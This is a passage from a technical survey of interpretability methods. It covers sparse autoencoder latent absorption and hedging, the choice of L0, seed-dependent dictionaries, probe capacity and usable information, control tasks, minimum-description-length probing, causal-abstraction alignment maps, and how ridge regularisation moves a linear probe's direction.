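The evidence for hedging in language models is less direct. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training them, along with copies that had no added latents. If the old latents had been mixing in concepts that the new latents now represented, their directions should lose those components. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along 64 random directions. Across widths from 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B,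 the difference was much larger at 4,096 latents and below, and it never reached zero. In one case, the old latent that lost the largest component to a new latent for web-page style sheets was one for the "rel" attribute, which web pages use to link style sheets and other files. The comparison with random directions may be too lenient, because training noise is unlikely to spread evenly over all directions.

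These results also show a drawback of Matryoshka SAEs. Their nested design discourages absorption, but the first block has to work alone like a narrow SAE, so it hedges. The two effects push the general latent's encoder in opposite directions, since hedging adds some of "dog" and absorption subtracts it. Chanin and colleagues therefore tried to cancel them out by adjusting each block's weight. In a toy model with one general concept and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner block gave nearly perfect latents. In language-model SAEs with five blocks, results on several benchmarks were best when each block had about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, although higher values worked better on one benchmark. The best choice is still a compromise, because a single weight can't always balance every pair of concepts.

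### Whether L0 has a correct value

Researchers usually treat L0 as a trade-off between fewer active latents and better reconstruction. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue instead that L0 has a correct value and that other values produce wrong latents. Most of their experiments used BatchTopK SAEs, which keep a fixed average number of the strongest activations per input, so the analyst can set L0 exactly without a sparsity penalty.

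Their smallest toy model had five concepts, of which two were active on average, and the first tended to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five. The researchers then initialized another SAE with the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four concepts each took on some of the first concept.

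A larger model had 50 concepts, of which an average of 11 were active. With L0 set to 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary under the same limit had an error of 4.88. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by reconstruction at equal sparsity, and here that comparison would have led them to reject the correct dictionary. Setting L0 too low affected every latent, while setting it too high, at 18, also produced mixed latents but left many correct.

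L0 is a target setting here, because training with an L0 of 5 and an L0 of 11 would still produce different dictionaries even with unlimited data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso can also say that the dictionary trained with an L0 of 5 is wrong, because they chose the directions that generated the data and can compare the dictionary with them.

Nobody has such a list for a real network, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a substitute. If each latent tracks one concept, most latents should be nearly at right angles to any input. They projected inputs onto all the latent directions, ranked the results and used a value near the middle as a score. In the toy model, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the score rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Small groups of latents also classified text best at an L0 of around 200, across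 more than 100 tasks. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

The classification results are the stronger evidence, since their labels don't come from the SAE. But the L0 that is best for those tasks may not be best for others. In the spelling study, the cleanest letter latents appeared at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half. The spelling study used a different type of SAE, so the comparison is loose, but it gives some reason to doubt that a single L0 is correct for everything. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso themselves suspect that, in one layer, an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others.

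### What the loss requires

One could also say that the loss defines what a latent is. On this view, an "animal" latent that is inactive on dogs is what the analyst asked for, and anyone who dislikes it should choose a different loss. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) supports this view by deriving conditions that every optimal dictionary must satisfy, whatever the data.

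One condition on pairs of latents uses the second latent's activation, rescaled by subtracting its mean and then dividing by the distance from the mean to the minimum. The negative of the cosine similarity between the two directions must lie in the range of values that this rescaled activation covers while the first latent is inactive.

In the animal example, the dog latent is active on 5% of inputs, so its rescaled activation is −1 when inactive and 19 when active. If the animal latent is active on every animal, the dog latent is never active without it. The dog latent's range when the animal latent is inactive is then the single value −1. This requires a similarity of 1, so the two latents would have to point the same way, and an optimal dictionary can't contain separate latents for "animal" and "dog". After absorption, the dog latent is active while the animal latent is not, so the range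 runs from −1 to 19 and any angle between the two latents is allowed.

A related condition explains hedging, where a latent absorbs part of a concept that the dictionary leaves out. If "labrador" has no latent of its own, for example, an optimal "dog" latent has to include some of the labrador direction. Dorrell also explains why SAEs trained on Gemma 2 contain pairs of latents that point in opposite directions and are active on 10% to 50% of inputs. For data that varies along a single line, the best dictionary needs one latent if more than half the points sit at the minimum, and two opposite latents otherwise. The loss can therefore produce such a pair even if the network has no two concepts that correspond to it.

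Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small and found no violations among 3,700 latents, or about 14 million ordered pairs, on the kind of text used for training. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia, on computer code, and when Dorrell applied the SAE to other layers. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and they come from an idealised version of the problem that doesn't restrict the encoder, but a real SAE seems to follow them closely. The absence of a latent for all animals is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the concept, because training would tend to remove such a latent even if the network represented it.

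### A theory in which true features exist

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, October 2026) gives a more optimistic account. It assumes that every activation vector is a sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed list, each with a nonnegative strength. These directions, called atomic features, must be distinct enough for the vector to determine which are present and how strongly. Peng and colleagues proved that no dictionary can reproduce all the vectors with fewer than $K$ active latents, and that a dictionary smaller than the list sometimes needs at least $2K$ active.

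The theorem requires every combination of $K$ features to occur, with strengths that vary freely. In the coloured-shapes example the strengths were always exactly 1, so it isn't a counterexample, even though the nine combinations need one active latent where the six parts need two. If a square could be more or less blue, a single "blue square" direction would no longer be enough.

A real SAE has too few latents to hold the whole list. Peng and colleagues proved that, under further assumptions, such a dictionary still recovers the most common features and that a wider one recovers more. When one feature implies another, a wide enough dictionary should have latents that activate with each. This prediction conflicts with absorption in the animal example, and two assumptions explain why.

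The first assumption is a limit on the number of active latents instead of a penalty on their activations. With a limit of two, the dictionary with one latent per concept and the absorption dictionary both reconstruct everything, so they tie. With a limit of one, only the absorption dictionary can reconstruct a dog. The second assumption is that a specific feature can be stronger than the general one. This breaks the tie, because subtracting a strong "dog" from a weak "animal" gives a negative number, which an SAE would turn into zero. Much of the disagreement depends on whether concepts in real networks vary in this way, which is an open question.

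Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents matched a direction in every wider SAE with a similarity of at least 0.7. Leask and colleagues found many novel latents, which is compatible with this result because they looked for matches to a wide SAE's latents in a narrow one. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most, the figure was at most 15%.

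General latents also returned at large widths. In an SAE with 2,048 latents, the latent for texts beginning with "a" was active on only 24% of those beginning with "ab". In an SAE with 131,072 latents, the corresponding latent was active on 95%. But the researchers had also raised the number of active latents from 32 to 128 between these two widths. When they used 128 in the narrower SAEs too, the dip at intermediate widths disappeared. Some of the splitting that researchers attribute to width may therefore come from having too few active latents.

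These results make atomic features more plausible but do not establish them, since a loss that favours common categories could also keep returning the same directions. The researchers have not yet tested the theory on the internal activations of language models, where most of the evidence for absorption comes from.

### Differences that come from the random seed

Two SAEs trained with the same settings can still learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, varied only the random seed, which fixes the starting weights. They paired latents one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs shared 42% of their latents when each had 32,768 latents and was trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% when each had 131,072 latents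 and was trained on Llama 3 8B. Even when nine SAEs were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the others, and some of these were easy to interpret.

This is much less agreement than the 94% that Leask and colleagues found between SAEs of equal width. Those SAEs had fewer latents and were trained with a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained this way agree more across seeds than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of active latents. They also found that agreement falls as width or the number of active latents rises. For wide TopK SAEs, a 40% match between two widths might therefore be no worse than the match between two seeds at the same width. To measure the effect of width or L0, an analyst needs to train SAEs with several seeds at each value.

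Width and L0 change which local minima the loss has, and the seed determines which of these many minima training reaches. For a given width and L0, the estimation target is therefore best understood as the full range of dictionaries that repeated runs would produce. Longer training increased the agreement between runs, so some of the variation is ordinary estimation error.

Many of the latents that don't recur across seeds may matter little. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the recurring latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others have weak effects and mostly respond to rare surface details of text. Together, though, they occupy lower-dimensional regions that do recur, much as different sets of arcs can tile the same circle.

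### Ablation scores that depend on the dictionary

When researchers have no ground truth to check a latent against, they often judge it by the effect of ablating it. The size of that effect can depend on where it is measured as well as on the network. A latent may be active on hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words), and researchers usually measure the effect at the token where the latent is most active. Noël (2026) pointed out in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* that this token depends on the dictionary, so two dictionaries are often compared at different places in the text.

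To isolate the effect, Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting weights, each with a different training choice, such as a lower learning rate or half as many active latents. On average, two SAEs selected the same token for only 13.9% of latents on Gemma 2 2B and 11.3% on Gemma 3 1B. Noël then measured how much of the variation in ablation scores came from the same latent behaving differently across SAEs. Measuring every SAE at shared tokens reduced this share from 7.6% to about zero on Gemma 2 2B and from 11.9% to 2.4% on Gemma 3 1B. Another way of choosing shared tokens left 6.3% on Gemma 3 1B, so the size of the correction is uncertain for that model.

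As the test collection grew from 96 to 1,536 passages, agreement on Gemma 2 2B fell from 18.1% to 10.0%, because each SAE had more tokens to choose from. The choice of token thus acts as a target setting, though the analyst may never notice making it.

Noël's SAEs were trained far less than public ones, and the comparison at shared tokens covers only latents that were active in all six SAEs at the same places. But the disagreement about tokens also appears in Gemma Scope, where pairs of SAEs selected the same token for 30% to 48% of their matched latents. This disagreement doesn't undermine the result about "short", because the spelling study always ablated latents at the word the model was spelling.

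## Probe capacity: whether information is present or easy to read

The spelling study used linear probes as the standard for judging SAE latents, but a probe's results also depend on its settings. To train a probe, a researcher runs a network on many inputs, records the activations at one layer, and labels each input for some property, such as whether a word is a noun. The researcher then trains a classifier to predict the label from the activations, leaving the network unchanged, and tests the classifier on new inputs. Researchers often take high accuracy as evidence that the layer represents the property.

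A probe's capacity is the range of functions it can learn. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, while a probe with hidden layers is a small neural network and can combine them in more complicated ways. Higher capacity often gives higher accuracy, which may improve the measurement or change what the probe measures, depending on what the researcher wants to know.

### What a perfect probe would measure

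Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that probing should estimate the mutual information between a label $T$ and the activations $R$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

The entropy $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. Computing $H(T \mid R)$ would require the true probability of each label given the activations, but a probe's average loss gives an upper bound. The loss on each example is $-\log_2 q$, where $q$ is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. Subtracting the average loss from $H(T)$ therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information. This bound is tightest for the probe with the lowest loss, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe available, however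 complex it is. On this view, a probe's capacity affects how closely it can estimate the mutual information but doesn't change the quantity being estimated.

However, mutual information reveals little about the network. No function of $R$ can contain more information about $T$ than $R$ does (the data-processing inequality). Each layer is a function of the one before, so information about a label can't increase from one layer to the next. It also can't decrease if no two inputs produce the same activations, because the activations then identify the input. Pimentel and colleagues consider this assumption mild, since a network maps a countable set of sentences into a continuous space, where two sentences are very unlikely to get exactly the same activations. Under this assumption, a perfect probe would measure the same amount of information at every layer, and that amount would depend on the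 language rather than the network.

Real probes fall well short of this ideal. Pimentel and colleagues probed multilingual BERT, a language model from Google, for parts of speech in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context. BERT's activations should identify the word, so they can't contain less information than fastText's vector. In English, the part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the remaining uncertainty was 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. But in Turkish it was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText, so BERT appeared to contain 0.13 bits less information, which is impossible. BERT came out ahead in only five languages. The comparison subtracts one imperfect probe's loss from another's, so it can have the wrong sign when BERT's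 probe has the larger error. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should work out how to define ease of extraction.

### Usable information

A definition of this kind appeared the same year. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors and define the information that this family can extract from $X$ about $Y$ as

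$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X), \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right].$$

Here $f[x](y)$ is the probability that the predictor $f$ assigns to the label $y$ given $x$, so $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average loss within the family. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest average loss without $x$. The family must include predictors that ignore $x$, so usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

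An encrypted message contains as much information as the original in Shannon's sense, but a reader without the key can use almost none of it. Decrypting the message creates usable information, even though processing cannot increase mutual information, according to the data-processing inequality. A network's layers can also create usable information by transforming their input.

For example, suppose a layer has two activations, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The label has an entropy of 1 bit, and the activations determine it completely, so the mutual information between the activations and the label is 1 bit.

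A linear logistic probe computes a score $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ and gives the label 1 a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Its average loss over the four possible inputs is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left[\log_2(1+e^{b}) + \log_2(1+e^{-w_1-b}) + \log_2(1+e^{-w_2-b}) + \log_2(1+e^{w_1+w_2+b})\right].$$

The four exponents add up to zero whatever the weights are. Since $\log_2(1+e^u)$ curves upwards, its average over the four exponents is at least its value at their average, $u = 0$, which is $\log_2 2 = 1$. So no linear probe can have a loss below 1 bit. A probe that always answers 50% achieves that loss, so a linear probe extracts 0 bits.

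A two-layer probe needs only two hidden units, $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. The combination $h_1 - 2h_2$ is 1 when the activations differ and 0 when they match. With a score of $20(h_1 - 2h_2) - 10$, the loss is about 0.00007 bits on every input. Larger weights bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the two-layer probe extracts 1 bit from the same activations.

If a neuron in the network's next layer computes the exclusive-or, a linear probe there also extracts 1 bit. A researcher using linear probes would report that the information appears between the two layers, while a colleague using two-layer probes would report that it was already present in the earlier layer. Both would be right, and more data would not reconcile them, so the probe family is a target setting. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed family of limited complexity, the estimate approaches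 the value for that family as the number of examples grows, with an error that typically shrinks as one over the square root of that number. The number of examples is therefore an estimation setting.

The right family of probes depends on what will use the information. If an engineer plans to monitor a model with a linear classifier, linear probes measure what that classifier could extract. They may not measure what the network itself can use, because its later layers are nonlinear and could compute an exclusive-or that a linear probe misses.

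### Control tasks

A probe with high capacity might learn a task from its training labels instead of reading off something the network has already computed. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, also gave probes a control task with random labels. They used ELMo, an early language model, and a standard collection of English text in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word occurred. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

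| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on real tags but differ greatly in how well they memorise. A rank limit of 10 restricts a linear probe to ten directions in the activations. Either this limit or a hidden layer of ten units reduced memorisation with little loss of accuracy. Dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes, but it made the probe with a hidden layer slightly less selective.

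Researchers usually add such restraints to prevent overfitting, which shows up as lower accuracy on new data than on the training data. But a probe that relies entirely on a memorised list of words and tags can do well on both, because most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences.

The best way to restrain a probe also depended on the task. Hewitt and Liang had probes predict which word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically, again with a random version of the task as a control. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the random one. Weight decay, which penalises large weights and also changes the direction that a linear probe finds, lowered these figures to 90.5% and 84.3%. Training on fewer sentences made tagging probes more selective but greatly reduced accuracy on the word-dependency task.

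Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. Linear probes tagged words with 97.2% accuracy from ELMo's first layer and 96.6% from its second, but their selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, so probes there may depend more on remembering each word's usual tag.

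Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. They also point out that a lookup table with no trained parameters would be the best possible model for the control task. Control tasks also test for only one thing a probe might do by itself, which is memorising. The exclusive-or probe has two hidden units, far too few to memorise random tags for thousands of words, yet it computes a function that the layer it reads has not computed. High selectivity is therefore good evidence that a probe isn't relying on a memorised word list, but not that the network has computed the property being probed for.

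### Counting the effort of learning

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one needs far more training examples. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include this difference in the measurement. They imagine a sender who knows the activations and the labels, and a receiver who knows only the activations. The sender uses a probe to compress the labels and tries to transmit them in as few bits as possible.

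In their online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block goes uncompressed. Both sides then train identical probes on it and use them to compress the second block, train again on everything sent so far, and continue. With $K$ possible labels and blocks $B_1, \dots, B_S$, the total codelength is

$$L = |B_1| \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \sum_{(x,y) \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y \mid x)},$$

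where $|B_1|$ is the number of labels in the first block, and $q_{j-1}(y \mid x)$ is the probability given to the correct label by the probe trained on all the blocks before block $j$. A probe that learns quickly saves bits from early on. Voita and Titov also use a variational code, which adds the cost of describing the probe's parameters to the cost of the labels given those parameters.

Voita and Titov repeated the tagging experiment with ten probes, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At ELMo's layer 0, which represents each word without its context, the probes scored about 93.6% on real tags and between 92.7% and 97.2% on random ones. Eight of the ten probes were more accurate on the random tags, which Voita and Titov count as the wrong ranking. Codelength was shorter for the real tags with every probe. With the online code, it was 163 to 173 kilobits for the real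 tags and 275 to 438 for the random ones.

Accuracy gives the wrong answer here only if the question is which labels are easier to learn. Layer 0 identifies the word, and the word completely determines its random tag. The word doesn't fully determine the real tag, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. Layer 0 therefore has more complete information about the random tags, and most of the accuracies reflect this, but the random tags are harder to learn.

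The amount of data can also affect the ranking. Once a large enough probe has memorised the random tags of a fixed vocabulary, further random tags add almost no bits to the code, while real tags keep adding bits because they are ambiguous. With enough text, the real tags would have the longer code. Under the limit test, the number of examples is normally an estimation setting, but for a codelength it helps define the quantity being measured.

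Codelength is less affected by random variation than accuracy is. When Voita and Titov changed only the random seed, ELMo's two upper layers switched places in accuracy, but their codelengths stayed clearly separated. Codelength also made the ranking less sensitive to the probe's size, at least in this experiment. But the sender and receiver still have to agree on a family of probes, a training procedure and a division of the data into blocks or, for the variational code, on a prior distribution over parameters. In the exclusive-or example, every linear probe needs at least 1 bit per label on average, so 10,000 labels would take at least 10,000 bits. A code based on two-layer probes would need far fewer once the probe had learned the rule.

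The choice of code can also reverse a result. Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version whose upper layers had random weights, on the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. At the second layer, the online code was shorter for the trained model (55 kilobits against 65), but the variational code was slightly shorter for the random one (54.3 kilobits against 56.8). Codelength is a useful measure of how hard labels are to learn, but it replaces part of the dependence on probe settings with a dependence on the choice of code.

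### Maps between a network and an algorithm

Probes can find information that a network never uses, so many researchers prefer to intervene on the activations. One such method, causal abstraction, tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, replaces part of the activations in one run with those from the other, and checks whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would if the corresponding intermediate value were replaced. Since the network may not store that value in particular neurons, the researcher first trains an invertible alignment map that rewrites the activations in new coordinates, then replaces some of those coordinates and converts the result back. The score is the share of replacements that produce the output predicted by the algorithm.

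The alignment map has a capacity, just as a probe does. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that unrestricted maps can align any network perfectly with any algorithm if five assumptions hold. The possible inputs must be countable, as sentences are. No two inputs may produce the same activations at any layer, and every layer must have activations that lead to each possible output. The algorithm's steps must fit the order of the network's layers, and the network must solve the task.

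The proof uses the map like a lookup table. Swapping coordinates creates only countably many new points, while uncountably many activation vectors produce each output. An unrestricted map can therefore send each new point to an activation vector that produces the output the algorithm requires.

In practice, researchers have to learn the map from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues tested how well this works. They trained small networks to decide whether two pairs of vectors are of the same type, either both equal or both unequal. They then measured how well the networks aligned with an algorithm that checks each pair separately. With linear maps, alignment was much worse in the third layer, but with non-linear maps it was nearly perfect in every layer and exceeded 80% even in untrained networks.

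They also used Pythia language models, which had to predict who receives a gift in sentences about two people. Non-linear maps perfectly aligned untrained models of every size with an algorithm for this task. The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models because they can't do the task, so this evidence is purely experimental. In the largest model, with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The scores of linear maps followed the model's progress more closely.

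Testing the map on different data can expose some of these alignments. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer align the untrained model, but non-linear maps still aligned the trained one perfectly. New test data don't always help, though. The researchers also trained networks to compute "A and B, or B and C" using one of two known algorithms: working out the two "and" statements first, or combining B with "A or C". At the second layer, linear maps gave the correct algorithm a perfect score and the other about 0.75 or 0.65, depending on the network. Non-linear maps gave both algorithms nearly perfect scores on held-out inputs. This gives some support to linear maps, but the researchers had trained these networks to store the intermediate values in fixed neurons, where a linear map can easily find them.

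Restricting maps to linear ones is reasonable for language models, but the evidence for doing so is limited. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that there was then no known example of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do represent some variables this way. However, most studies had searched with linear maps, which would probably have missed such an example.

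Even linear maps can find variables that a network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such maps could align Pythia-1B with a deliberately absurd rule in which a sentence about a man takes a singular verb and a sentence about a woman takes a plural one. Rotations, the usual choice of map, had some effect but didn't align the model with the rule consistently. Adding an invertible linear transformation of just two coordinates after the rotation produced consistent alignment.

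A hypothetical network with two activations, $g$ and $v$, shows why the extra capacity matters. The activation $g$ is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and no later layer uses it. The activation $v$ controls the verb, which is plural when $v$ is above 0, and $v$ is −3 in every ordinary sentence. Swapping one coordinate of a rotation can change $v$ by at most half the difference in $g$, which raises it only to −2. A linear map can instead use the coordinates $2g + v$ and $g$. For a woman, the first coordinate is −1. Putting that value into a sentence about a man leaves $g$ at −1 and makes $v$ equal to $-1 - 2(-1) = 1$, so the verb becomes plural. The intervention changes the verb through a connection with gender that the map created.

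No researcher would believe the rule about men and women, but a similar mistake is easier to make in arithmetic. One hypothesis from an earlier benchmark was that language models add two-digit numbers by using a variable for whether to carry the one. In Llama 3.1 8B, rotations failed to find this variable, but the richer maps found it. However, when the researchers removed the two dimensions that the map used, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The direction that distinguished sums with a carry was also at right angles to the one that changed the answer, whereas the corresponding directions for subject-verb agreement were not. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the small drop doesn't prove that the model never uses those dimensions, but it makes the richer map's carry variable much less convincing.

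## Probe regularisation: which direction a linear probe returns

A linear probe's weights form a direction in activation space. Researchers measure how far an activation lies along this direction to detect a concept, or add the direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour, which is called steering. Analysts usually penalise large weights, which is called regularisation, to make the probe more accurate on new data. But the penalty also rotates the probe's direction, and would do so even with unlimited data.

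### From the best separator to the difference of means

Suppose half the examples have the concept and the label $y = 1$, and the other half have $y = -1$. A probe predicts the label from the activations $x$ as $w^\top x + b$, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(w^\top x + b - y)^2\right] + \alpha\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The second term is the squared, or ridge, penalty, and α is its strength. Let δ be the difference between the two class means and Σ the covariance within the classes. The covariance of all the activations together is then $\Sigma + \delta\delta^\top/4$, and their covariance with the label is $\delta/2$. Setting the gradient with respect to $w$ to zero gives

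$$\left(\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\delta\delta^\top + \alpha I\right)w = \tfrac{1}{2}\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad (\Sigma + \alpha I)\,w = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{4}\delta^\top w\right)\delta.$$

The last bracket is a single positive number, which affects only the length of $w$. The probe's direction is therefore

$$w \propto (\Sigma + \alpha I)^{-1}\delta.$$

As α goes to 0, this becomes $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, the direction that best separates the classes relative to the spread within them. As α grows, $\alpha I$ dominates Σ, and the direction approaches δ, the difference between the class means. Logistic probes, which are more common in practice, have similar limits. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) proved that an unpenalised logistic probe also finds $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ when both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance and data are unlimited.

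For example, take two activations with

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \delta = (1, 0).$$

The classes differ only in the first activation, but the two activations tend to rise and fall together within each class. The formula gives the direction $(1, -0.9/(1+\alpha))$. In the table, separation is the distance between the classes' average scores divided by the standard deviation of scores within a class. The accuracy assumes Gaussian classes and a threshold halfway between their average scores.

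| Penalty α | Direction | Angle from δ | Separation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.9) | 42° | 2.29 | 87% |
| 1 | (1, −0.45) | 24° | 1.60 | 79% |
| Growing without limit | (1, 0) | 0° | 1.00 | 69% |

The second activation has the same average in both classes, so it could not detect the concept by itself. It helps the probe because it shares most of its noise with the first. Subtracting 0.9 times the second activation from the first cancels the shared noise and lowers the variance within each class from 1 to 0.19, without changing the difference between the class averages.

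The data vary independently along (1, 1), with variance 1.9, and along (1, −1), with variance 0.1. The vector δ has equal components along the two directions. The probe divides each component by that direction's variance plus the penalty α, a form of shrinkage that also appears in learning-coefficient estimates. At α = 0, (1, −1) therefore gets 19 times as much weight as (1, 1). At α = 1 the ratio is 2.6, and it approaches 1 as α grows.

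### Filters and patterns

Brain researchers met the same problem when they trained classifiers on recordings from many sensors. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a filter from a pattern. A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the recordings, while a pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each sensor. In one of the paper's examples, the first sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. The best filter subtracts the second from the first, so both sensors get equally large weights. A surgeon who used large weights to locate a brain function could therefore cut in the wrong place.

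In the two-activation example, (1, −0.9) is a filter and (1, 0) is the pattern. A filter can detect a concept well without showing where or how the network encodes it, because some of its weights may only cancel noise. An activation's weight can even have the opposite sign to the concept's effect on that activation.

Haufe and colleagues proved that multiplying a filter by the covariance of all the data gives the pattern for the filter's output, up to a scale factor. For (1, −0.9), this gives (0.44, 0), which correctly points along δ. But for the penalised probe (1, −0.45), it gives (0.845, 0.45), which makes the second activation look about half as involved as the first. This happens because the penalised probe's output still contains some of the shared noise, and the conversion gives a nonzero value to every activation that covaries with that output. An analyst who has the labels can avoid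 this by computing the difference of means directly.

Haufe and colleagues also simulated 100 datasets with 64 sensors and a known pattern. The filter from unpenalised logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. A squared penalty raised this to 0.76, as expected if the penalty moves the direction towards δ. The recovered patterns had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99 with or without a penalty, so the penalties were apparently too mild to make the conversion inaccurate.

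*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) applied the distinction to artificial networks, where researchers had been using classifier weights as concept directions. It reported that these directions change with the penalty and the random seed, especially when data are scarce.

### Detecting a concept and changing behaviour

If a probe's direction partly cancels noise, adding it to the activations may be an inefficient way to change the model's behaviour. Marks and Tegmark tested this on Llama 2 models with simple true and false statements. They found one direction by logistic regression and another by difference of means, then added or subtracted each while the model judged whether translations of Spanish words were correct. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model judged false statements true as confidently as it normally does true ones, or the reverse.

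In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means direction learned from statements about cities scored 0.77 at making false statements seem true, while the logistic regression direction scored 0.13. The two probes classified the translations about equally well. The difference of means had the larger effect in all ten comparisons on this model, but in only seven of ten on the 70-billion-parameter model, where most of the gaps were small.

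The logistic directions may have had less effect partly because of how the researchers scaled the directions. They chose each length so that adding the vector would move the probe's score for an average false statement to that of an average true one. In the two-activation example, this rule gives a push of (1, 0) along the difference of means and a shorter push of (0.55, −0.50) along the best separator.

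Later experiments removed this problem by tuning the strength of the push. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models and chose the best strength for each method and concept. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random text containing the concept above a random one without it. The difference of means and a linear probe nearly tied, at 0.942 and 0.940. But when another language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2, the difference of means scored 0.239 and the probe 0.098. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, so neither direction steered well.

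These studies compare only the two ends of the range. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, followed the whole path $(\Sigma + \alpha I)^{-1}\delta$ in three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They made the pushes comparable by adjusting each one until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. They expressed the penalty $\alpha$ as a multiple of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension.

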